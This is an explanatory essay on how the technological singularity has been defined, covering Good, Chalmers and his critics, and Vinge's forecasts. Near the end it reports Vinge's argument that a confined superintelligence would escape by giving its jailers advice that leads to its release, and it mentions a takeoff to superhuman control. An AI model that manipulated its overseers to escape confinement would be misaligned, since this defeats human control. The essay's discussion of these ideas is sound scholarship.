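# Definitions of the Technological Singularity as a Threshold in the Growth of Intelligence

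## Where the word "singularity" comes from

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technological or intellectual growth changes in kind. The phrase has circulated since the 1980s, at first mostly among computer scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers, and later among philosophers and economists too. They disagree about what it means. Some use it for the arrival of machines more intelligent than any person. Others mean a date at which a growth curve goes to infinity, or the furthest point in the future about which anyone today can sensibly reason. Some people think the event is decades away, some think it has begun, and many critics doubt that there is any such point.

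Part of the trouble comes from the word "singularity", which has long had a technical meaning in mathematics and has a different one in physics. Writers on technology borrow sometimes from one field and sometimes from the other, and the conclusions they can fairly draw depend on which meaning they use.

### Growth that runs to infinity by a fixed date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. A simple example is 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. A quantity that changes over time can also have a singularity. If it equals 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date, both measured in years, then it is 0.1 ten years before T and 1 one year before. It reaches about 10 with five weeks left and about 100 with under four days left, and it has no value at T.

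The table compares this curve, a hyperbola, with two more familiar kinds of growth. All three start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year. T is year 10, and the last column is 1/(T − t) multiplied by ten so that it starts at 1.

| Year t | Linear: 1 + 0.1t | Exponential: e^(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5 |
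| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant, here 6.9 years. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises, from 10 per cent a year at the start to 20 at year 5, 100 at year 9 and 1,000 five weeks before year 10. The first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to ten, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. A finite-time singularity is a date like this, before which a quantity in a model exceeds every finite level.

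The curves differ because the current size, x, affects the growth rate differently in each. Linear growth has a constant rate, dx/dt = 0.1. Exponential growth has a rate proportional to the current size, dx/dt = 0.1x, as with bacteria that each divide at a fixed pace. Hyperbolic growth has a rate proportional to the square of the current size, dx/dt = 0.1x². Bacteria would grow this way if they sped up one another's division, so that each cell in a colony twice the size divided twice as fast.

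An exponential curve, then, has no singularity. On ordinary axes it seems to have a "knee" where it turns upward, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the axes. The exponential in the table seems to take off near year 40 when plotted over fifty years, but those same fifty years look flat when it is plotted over a hundred. The inventor Ray Kurzweil builds his case for the singularity on exponential trends in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he concedes that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". Even growth faster than any exponential doesn't always produce a singularity. A quantity that grows like e^(t²) has a percentage growth rate that rises without limit, yet it is finite on every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls attention to this neglected class of curves, which lies between exponentials and curves with a singularity.

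An infinity in a model, such as the one at T, usually means that the model stops applying at or before that point. After year 10 the formula gives negative numbers (−1 at year 20), which make no sense for a population or a stock of computers. The simplest model of a queue, such as one at a post-office counter, also has an infinity. The average time a customer spends there is the service time divided by (1 − load), where the load is the share of the clerk's capacity that arriving customers use up. If serving someone takes a minute, the average is two minutes at half load, ten at 90 per cent and a hundred at 99 per cent. At full load the formula has no value. No customer waits forever, but the queue keeps lengthening, so there is no longer a stable average.

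Mathematicians also call a point singular if a function loses some regularity there, even if it stays finite. The function |x|, for example, equals 0 at zero but has a sharp corner there. Vernor Vinge (2005) relies on this broader sense, in which nothing needs to become infinite, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. An economy whose growth rate suddenly jumped from 3 to 30 per cent a year would qualify. This makes the claim much easier to satisfy, but the author must then explain which regularity is supposed to fail.

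### The centre of a black hole and its edge

In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains the leading idea in terms of paths that end. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a traveller could follow such a path and "run out of world" after a finite time by her own watch. Black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, typically contain a singularity at the centre, and the curvature of spacetime may grow without bound on the way in. Many physicists take this as evidence that general relativity fails there and that a better theory would describe something else. Others think singularities may be real and a source of new physics.

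The event horizon is separate from the singularity. It is the boundary of the black hole, and no signal from inside it can reach the outside. For a non-rotating black hole of mass M, it lies at a radius of 2GM/c² (G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light), or about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun. Nothing physical is infinite there. The physics dictionary entry *Event Horizon* points out that a traveller falling through would notice nothing at the moment of crossing, because the boundary depends on the structure of the whole spacetime and no local measurement can detect it. In the oldest coordinates for describing a black hole, one term becomes infinite at the horizon, but physicists found other coordinates in which the infinity disappears. They call this a coordinate singularity. Longitude has a similar problem at the North Pole, where it is undefined even though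 the Earth's surface there is ordinary.

Physics has no settled definition of "singularity". The Stanford entry reports that nobody has a fully satisfactory strict definition in terms of such paths. Curiel's *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole* finds that physicists in different fields also disagree about what a black hole is.

Writers on technology have mostly compared the singularity to an event horizon. Vinge lists the physical analogy next to the mathematical one, describing a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Kurzweil concedes in the book's *Epilogue* that no measurable attribute will reach an infinite level, but defends the word by arguing that seeing past the historical event is as hard as seeing past an event horizon. Amnon Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy* that the technological term appears to come from black holes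 rather than mathematics.

A quantity can grow to infinity without becoming unpredictable, and the future can be hidden without anything becoming infinite. The curve 10/(10 − t) grows without limit as t approaches year 10, but the formula gives its value at every earlier date. An event horizon hides what is behind it, although physical quantities at the horizon stay finite. Evidence that a trend is hyperbolic is therefore not evidence that the future is unknowable, and an argument that we cannot foresee what smarter minds would do does not support any particular growth curve. A definition based on the mathematical singularity needs to specify a quantity and its law of growth, while one based on the horizon needs to specify the observer and the observer's position.

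### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

Eden's derivation fits poorly with the earliest known use of the word in this connection, which appeared in a mathematical journal several years before "black hole" became the usual name. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He writes that this acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them" could not go on.

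The obituary contains nothing more on the subject. The sentence closes a paragraph about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to care less for abstract science, and the text then turns to his sense of humour. In December 1957 Ulam sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a draft "written in haste" to meet a deadline, with the sentence already in it, and Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word" (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

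"Essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions. The function 1/z has a simpler singularity at zero, where its size goes to infinity. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there, because however close to zero one looks, it comes as near as one likes to every possible value and settles on none. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a point where the outcome can't be predicted from the approach, which is closer to the idea of unpredictability than to a curve shooting upward. "Essential" is also an ordinary English adjective, so this reading is weak evidence of what he meant. Still, Ulam uses another mathematical metaphor on the next page of the obituary, where he describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method for extending a function beyond the region where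 it is known.

Later writers have made the remark firmer than it is. Eden has von Neumann forecasting the arrival of the singularity, but Ulam describes only an appearance of approaching one. Kurzweil calls it von Neumann's statement, but Ulam attributes it to "one conversation" and leaves open which of the two men chose the word. He gives no date or growth rate and doesn't mention machines, computers or intelligence, although von Neumann had spent years on computing. He describes technology in general as accelerating, and human affairs "as we know them" as unable to continue, which is a much weaker claim than the end of humanity. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

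John von Neumann's (1955) own essay on accelerating technology, *Can We Survive Technology?*, supports Vinge's reading, because superhuman minds play no part in its argument. It argues that for nearly two centuries industrial societies had room to spread. Faster machinery mostly made things happen over a larger area rather than sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. That room is running out because the Earth has a fixed size. Von Neumann expected the resulting crisis to grow well beyond earlier patterns by 1980 and thought that nobody could say how it would end. In a closing passage, reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he attributes the trouble partly to reaching "certain critical relationships", in that the effects of technology are now of the same order of magnitude as the globe. Nothing shows that he and Ulam were discussing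 this argument in their conversation, but the essay is the closest thing there is to von Neumann's own version.

### What a threshold definition has to supply

A threshold is a stated condition on a stated quantity, which a system either meets or does not. To define one, an author has to supply the quantity, the condition, the system they apply to, and a way to tell whether the system meets the condition. The post-office counter example has all four. The quantity is the load, the condition is that the load reaches 1, the system is the counter, and anyone with a watch and a notepad can check. Von Neumann's essay comes fairly close, with the reach of technology as the quantity, the size of the Earth as the threshold value, and the whole industrial world as the system. The sentence in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann specifies little beyond the system, which is the human race.

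Definitions can easily leave out which systems are being compared. "More intelligent than humans" might compare one machine with one person, one machine with a university, or all the machines in the world with all the people. There is no reason to expect machines to surpass humans in all three comparisons at the same time.

A threshold can also be exactly defined even if an observer can't detect it. An event horizon is an exact boundary, but a traveller crossing it has no instrument that registers the crossing. Similarly, the quantity that follows the hyperbola is finite on every date before T, so no measurement ever shows it to be infinite, and an observer can only judge which curve fits the data so far. This is hard to do early on. At year 2 the exponential in the table is 1.22 and the hyperbola is 1.25, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide.

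People now disagree about whether the singularity has already arrived. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that we are not. Without an agreed test, neither side can prove the other wrong. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) had complained that nobody had proposed a way to measure whether the singularity had arrived, and they offered one. They listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and gave each a starting probability of 50 per cent. They then revised these probabilities in light of seven milestones, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.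 Seven of the probabilities rose, while the other two, including the one for initiative, did not change. The average came to 83 per cent, which Lara and colleagues read as the chance that artificial general intelligence will be achieved. Because this figure is a degree of belief about a future event, it does not show whether any existing system has crossed the threshold.

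## Good and Chalmers: machines that design better machines

Ulam's remark about an approaching singularity concerned technology in general. The version that philosophers mostly argue about starts with a machine and comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) proposed a theory of how groups of neurons work together, because he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without knowing more about brains or thinking. Later writers have mostly drawn on one paragraph of the paper.

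### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...". Quotations of the passage often omit this condition, but Nick Bostrom includes it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in an extract on Bookmate.

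Suppose people build a machine, M, that is better than they are at designing machines. M's best design is then better than anything people could have built, including M. If greater intelligence always brings greater skill at design, M's successor can also design a machine better than itself, and so can every machine after it. This gives an endless series of better machines, but the argument doesn't establish how much better each one is. The improvements could shrink so that the series never passes a fixed limit, just as the numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on keep rising but never reach 2.

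A machine crosses the threshold when it is better at designing machines than the people who built it. "Far surpass all" is a much stronger condition. A machine that couldn't follow a joke or draft a contract would still start the series if it could design machines better than its makers could. Good (1959) had set a weaker condition in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to this lecture.

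Good's 1965 definition may be too weak because it compares the machine with one man at a time. Large teams build computers, so the machine has to outdo a whole team to improve on itself.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had also described how the series might begin. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He called a development of science "explosive" if it was "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes the pace of research rather than the intelligence of any machine. He gave two reasons it might not happen. Machine intelligence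 might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not, and a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy for selfishness was to let the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978. Three years later he allowed more time, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but doesn't test his conditional claim about what would follow once such a machine existed.

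### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense is technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable. The very strict sense is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which he considers the core one, in which the singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

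He then defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Intelligence here is a matter of behaviour, so it makes no difference to the argument whether the machines are conscious, and running the same mind faster does not count as making it more intelligent. The argument has three premises:

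1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to go no further.

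Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

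The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making the copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible. If the first AI were an emulated brain, Chalmers expects that it would help people to find an extendible method. The method only has to extend from the intelligence of an average person to just above that of the most intelligent person.

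Chalmers uses Good's idea in his third premise. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if the gap is at least δ. He argues that each machine in the series will create one significantly more intelligent than itself, so enough generations will produce AI++. Each step is therefore at least δ, whereas Good's steps could be arbitrarily small. This minimum comes from the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

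### What happens when the gains shrink

Suppose the best human designers score 100 on a scale of ability where percentages make sense, and the first machine they build scores 110. If proportionality holds, a designer that is 10 per cent better builds machines that are 10 per cent better, so the second machine scores 121, the third 133.1 and the nth 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns by halving the percentage gain each time, which gives gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The table also includes a gentler decline, in which the nth gain is 10/n per cent, giving 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on.

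| Generation | Every gain 10% | Each gain half the last | nth gain 10/n % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 20 | 673 | 121.4 | 142.2 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With a constant gain, the score passes a hundred times the human level at generation 49. With halving gains, it never reaches 122, even though every machine is better than its maker, as in Good's reasoning. With the gentler decline, the score grows without limit but takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

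A small difference in how quickly the gains shrink greatly changes the level the score reaches. If each gain is 98 per cent of the last, the score passes a hundred times the human level at generation 144 and eventually levels off at about 130 times. If each gain is 97 per cent of the last, it levels off at about 26 times. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few generations.

The table shows gains per generation, so the pace in years depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, constant gains produce an ordinary exponential curve and a hundredfold improvement in 49 years. If every generation takes a week, the same improvement takes less than a year. Chalmers justifies "soon after" with an extra premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. Even then, growth need not become infinite. Forethought finds that a curve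 reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the shrinking series as an objection in a symposium on Chalmers's article. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that his definitions already exclude it, since every step must be at least δ. This is logically correct. In the halving example, δ is 10 but the second machine leads the first by only 5.5 points, so it isn't significantly more intelligent and the series stops at AI₁. Chalmers accepts that the question then becomes whether the next significant step will always be available. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it.

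Chalmers argues only briefly for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of more than 10 per cent. Among humans, a fairly small difference in ability enabled Turing to design a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Even if machines far past the human level turn out to be impossible, he adds, greater speed and numbers might achieve much of the same effect. A being that did in one second what took the Manhattan Project years would still be many levels beyond us.

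In the same reply, Chalmers repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Yet nobody expects one, and there are two obstacles: a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce teachers who are 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument needs to explain how designing AI differs from teaching. One plausible answer is that a designer can change the pupil's brain, but that removes only the second obstacle.

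### Doing without "intelligence"

The argument so far has assumed a single scale of intelligence that covers people, mice and machines, but Chalmers thinks he can do without one. He replaces intelligence with any capacity, G, that amplifies itself. A capacity does this if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if each successor with 10 per cent more G than its creator can create systems with at least 10 per cent more G than its creator could. In his example, G is programming ability. If the best human programmers score 100 and can write a program that scores 110, that program can write one that scores at least 121. The first column of the table follows without any mention of intelligence.

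An explosion in programming ability might be of little interest by itself, since programs could become ever better at writing programs that write programs, and at nothing else. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, H, which stands for something people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He requires only that a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H. If a hundredfold increase in H needs a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations at gains of 10 per cent each, instead of the 49 it would take if H rose in proportion to G. G can also lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to create systems that have H, just as a brilliant designer could design happy machines without being happy.

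Chalmers sums this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that the systems use their capacities. Any of the three could fail. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to self-amplification, but he thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is motivational, because people or the machines themselves may decline to build the next generation or prevent others from doing so.

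Chalmers's version fits the idea of a threshold better than Good's does, because one can choose a capacity G that has a test and see whether people can build a system that scores higher than they do. A higher score would show only that the series of machines can start. Self-amplification is a claim about dozens of later machines, so testing the first one cannot confirm it.

### Pigliucci's complaint about vagueness

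The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and found very little in it to assess. In a post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complains that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for the premises, and left critics to prove him wrong. He objects to extrapolating from the growth of computing power to the growth of intelligence. He adds that, because the list of defeaters is open-ended, the argument amounts to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false. He also reports that when audience members asked how anyone could measure intelligence, Chalmers appealed to a quantity G without specifying what it was, which abilities it was connected to, or how.

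The published article answers much of this. It defines the three levels, argues for each premise, and rejects extrapolation from hardware, arguing that software is the bigger bottleneck. It also restricts defeaters to things that stop a system from using a capacity it already has, so running out of possible improvements would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

Pigliucci's point about defeaters still has some force when it comes to resources. Suppose a machine knows how to design a better successor but would need more chips than the world can make. We could say that the machine lacks the capacity, or that it has the capacity but is prevented from using it. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line between the two is blurred and says that this will not matter much. But it matters for testing the argument, because a shortage of chips would refute the third premise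 if the machine lacks the capacity, but not if the machine is only prevented from using it.

The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Saying that AI++ is as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse requires a way to compare differences in intelligence, and Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts his argument to scales that agree well enough with our intuitions, but nobody has said which scales those are. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too human-centred, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. That is a good reason to be interested in the result, but it doesn't identify which scale to use.

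### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the singularity hypothesis, which he takes to be the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

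One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish in the shallows are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, doubling hardware capacity about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and they compensated with vastly more labour and money.

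Another of Thorstad's reasons is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. He also cites physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the energy a chip can take without overheating. His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise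 in those odds.

Thorstad also argues that the Turing example shows at most that proportionality held at one moment, very early in computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the difference in design skill between Turing and an average person was small, or whether his machines could design anything. These criticisms are convincing, and they remove most of the direct support that Chalmers gave for the proportionality thesis.

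Thorstad's objections do not show that the thesis is false. His 2022 working paper, which has the same title as the published version, called the growth assumptions "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which fits his argument better. He also requires faster growth for an explosion than Chalmers does. He counts a doubling of intelligence every two years, which would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase, as too slow. That rate would easily satisfy Chalmers's third premise, which allows decades. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold for only some fifty generations of 10 per cent gains. Thorstad would reply that even a mild decline adds up over that many generations, and the difference between 98 and 97 per cent above supports this.

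Falling research productivity alone doesn't determine how fast the gains decline, however. Each generation of machines faces harder problems than the one before, but it also supplies more or better research. If the new machines do 10 per cent more research and the next 10 per cent improvement requires 10 per cent more, the gains hold steady. If it requires 12 per cent more, they begin to shrink. The chip industry met its growing need for research by hiring more people, but in a self-improving series the machines would supply the extra research.

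### Answers to Thorstad

In *rebooting the singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, consider whether more research can make up for harder problems. They present evidence on progress in machine learning that makes strong growth plausible, and model the conditions under which it would occur. By default, their model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the available computing power, after allowing for better software. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they announced the paper, objected that two copies of one system are not like two people with different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked the critic to imagine copying a talented engineer, Ava. The copies would start out alike, but they could retrain and develop their own ideas, and a company that hired ordinary engineers instead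 would soon have to settle for less able ones. The critic agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

This disagreement matters for the proportionality thesis because if a thousand copies do the work of only fifty people, the machines' contribution to research grows more slowly than their number, and diminishing returns set in sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the picture mixed, but finds some evidence that the returns to software research could be high enough for software improvements alone to produce faster-than-exponential growth. This evidence supports the thesis better than the Turing example does, but it falls well short of establishing it over fifty generations.

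Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker hypothesis that they consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad rejects the weaker version as backpedalling in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast episode with Jacob Haimes (2025). He accepts Chalmers's point that one can replace "intelligence" with scores on a large collection of tests. But he describes the weaker version as a claim that AI will improve until it reaches roughly human level, with no acceleration and no machines orders of magnitude beyond us. Until very recently, he says, everybody agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth.

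Thorstad is right that a human-level machine would not be a singularity in Good's sense or Chalmers's. But he overstates the earlier agreement if acceleration has to mean faster-than-exponential growth. Chalmers said in 2010 that his core sense did not require anything to go to infinity, and the constant percentage gains in his argument produce only exponential growth if every generation takes the same time. According to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could soon change the abilities of language models in ways that matter for safety. Such a change could be dangerous even if it stopped far below AI++, as it would if the gains halved with each generation.

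## Vinge: superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Chalmers and his critics disagree about how far a series of machines, each designing the next, would get. Vernor Vinge cared more about what anyone could know about the world such machines would produce. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and his version of the singularity began as a problem for novelists.

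### A wall across the future

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes that interview and part of a short article he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the article he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he said that one can often see where an author has kept superhuman minds offstage so that the story can still be about human-scale characters.

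Vinge's 1983 article compares the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which is the singularity itself rather than the event horizon around it. At a singularity, according to the physicist Stephen Hawking, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would ..." (quoted by the Long Now Foundation). This would be true for everyone, whereas a horizon only blocks the view from outside. Vinge has also used the horizon image. In his novel *Across Realtime*, the characters spend a period sealed off from the world and come out to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared.

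### Three claims under one name

In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge makes three distinct claims. He predicts that technology will create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that once these entities drive progress, it will become much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities. He also predicts that people will reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge uses "the Singularity" for all three. He first applies the term to the point where models fail, then writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and later refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

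Vinge credits Good with describing the runaway, but he explains it by the speed of trial and error. Natural selection tests a variation by producing an animal that lives or dies. People can try out an idea in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thinks machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He calls the result "an exponential runaway". In 1998 he agreed that the word "singularity" wrongly suggests that something becomes infinite.

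### Four routes and a window of dates

Vinge lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. People could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up. People and computers might become so closely linked that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He didn't think this meant the Singularity had arrived, so a test score can't be his condition for it, and he gives no other in the essay.

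The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The window covers only the creation of such intelligence. In notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) still considers the window reasonable, and he estimates the length of the transition to superhuman control separately. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" would take decades or perhaps more than a century.

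Vinge based the window largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He reports that at a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubled every two years, engineers would close the smaller gap by about 2012 and the larger one by about 2058. If the gap was the larger one, Vinge thought the Singularity might never come, because people would be unable to automate hardware design and progress would level off.

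By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest objection was that people might have powerful enough hardware but be unable to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same amount, so exponential improvement in hardware allows only linear improvement in software. When he first proposed the law in 1998, he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness in mind. He did suggest watching how engineers built their largest systems. If they kept using conventional, deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if they turned to non-deterministic, biological ones, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train large neural networks instead of writing the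 rules by hand, which is close to the second approach.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge disputes the idea that people could safely confine a superintelligence. In his example, a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has a year to think for every 32 seconds of theirs. He argues that the prisoner would eventually find some helpful advice to give them that incidentally led to escape. Vinge calls a mind that is human except for its speed weakly superhuman. He guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times human speed, it would experience a single week as about nineteen thousand years.

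Vinge uses "strong superhumanity" to mean intelligence that differs from human intelligence in kind, not only in speed. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. Chalmers later made the same distinction and did not count a faster copy of a mind as a more intelligent one.

A weakly superhuman mind would do roughly what a person could do with a great deal of time, so forecasters could still use what they know about people, although the results would arrive very quickly. Vinge expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Forecasters could then no longer assume separate people with lasting interests, an assumption on which most of psychology and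 economics depends. Vinge thinks our ordinary ideas of good and evil depend on it too. These expectations are a good reason to think existing models will do badly, but they are also a fairly detailed forecast of what lies beyond the supposed limit of prediction.

### Hanson's discussion in 1998

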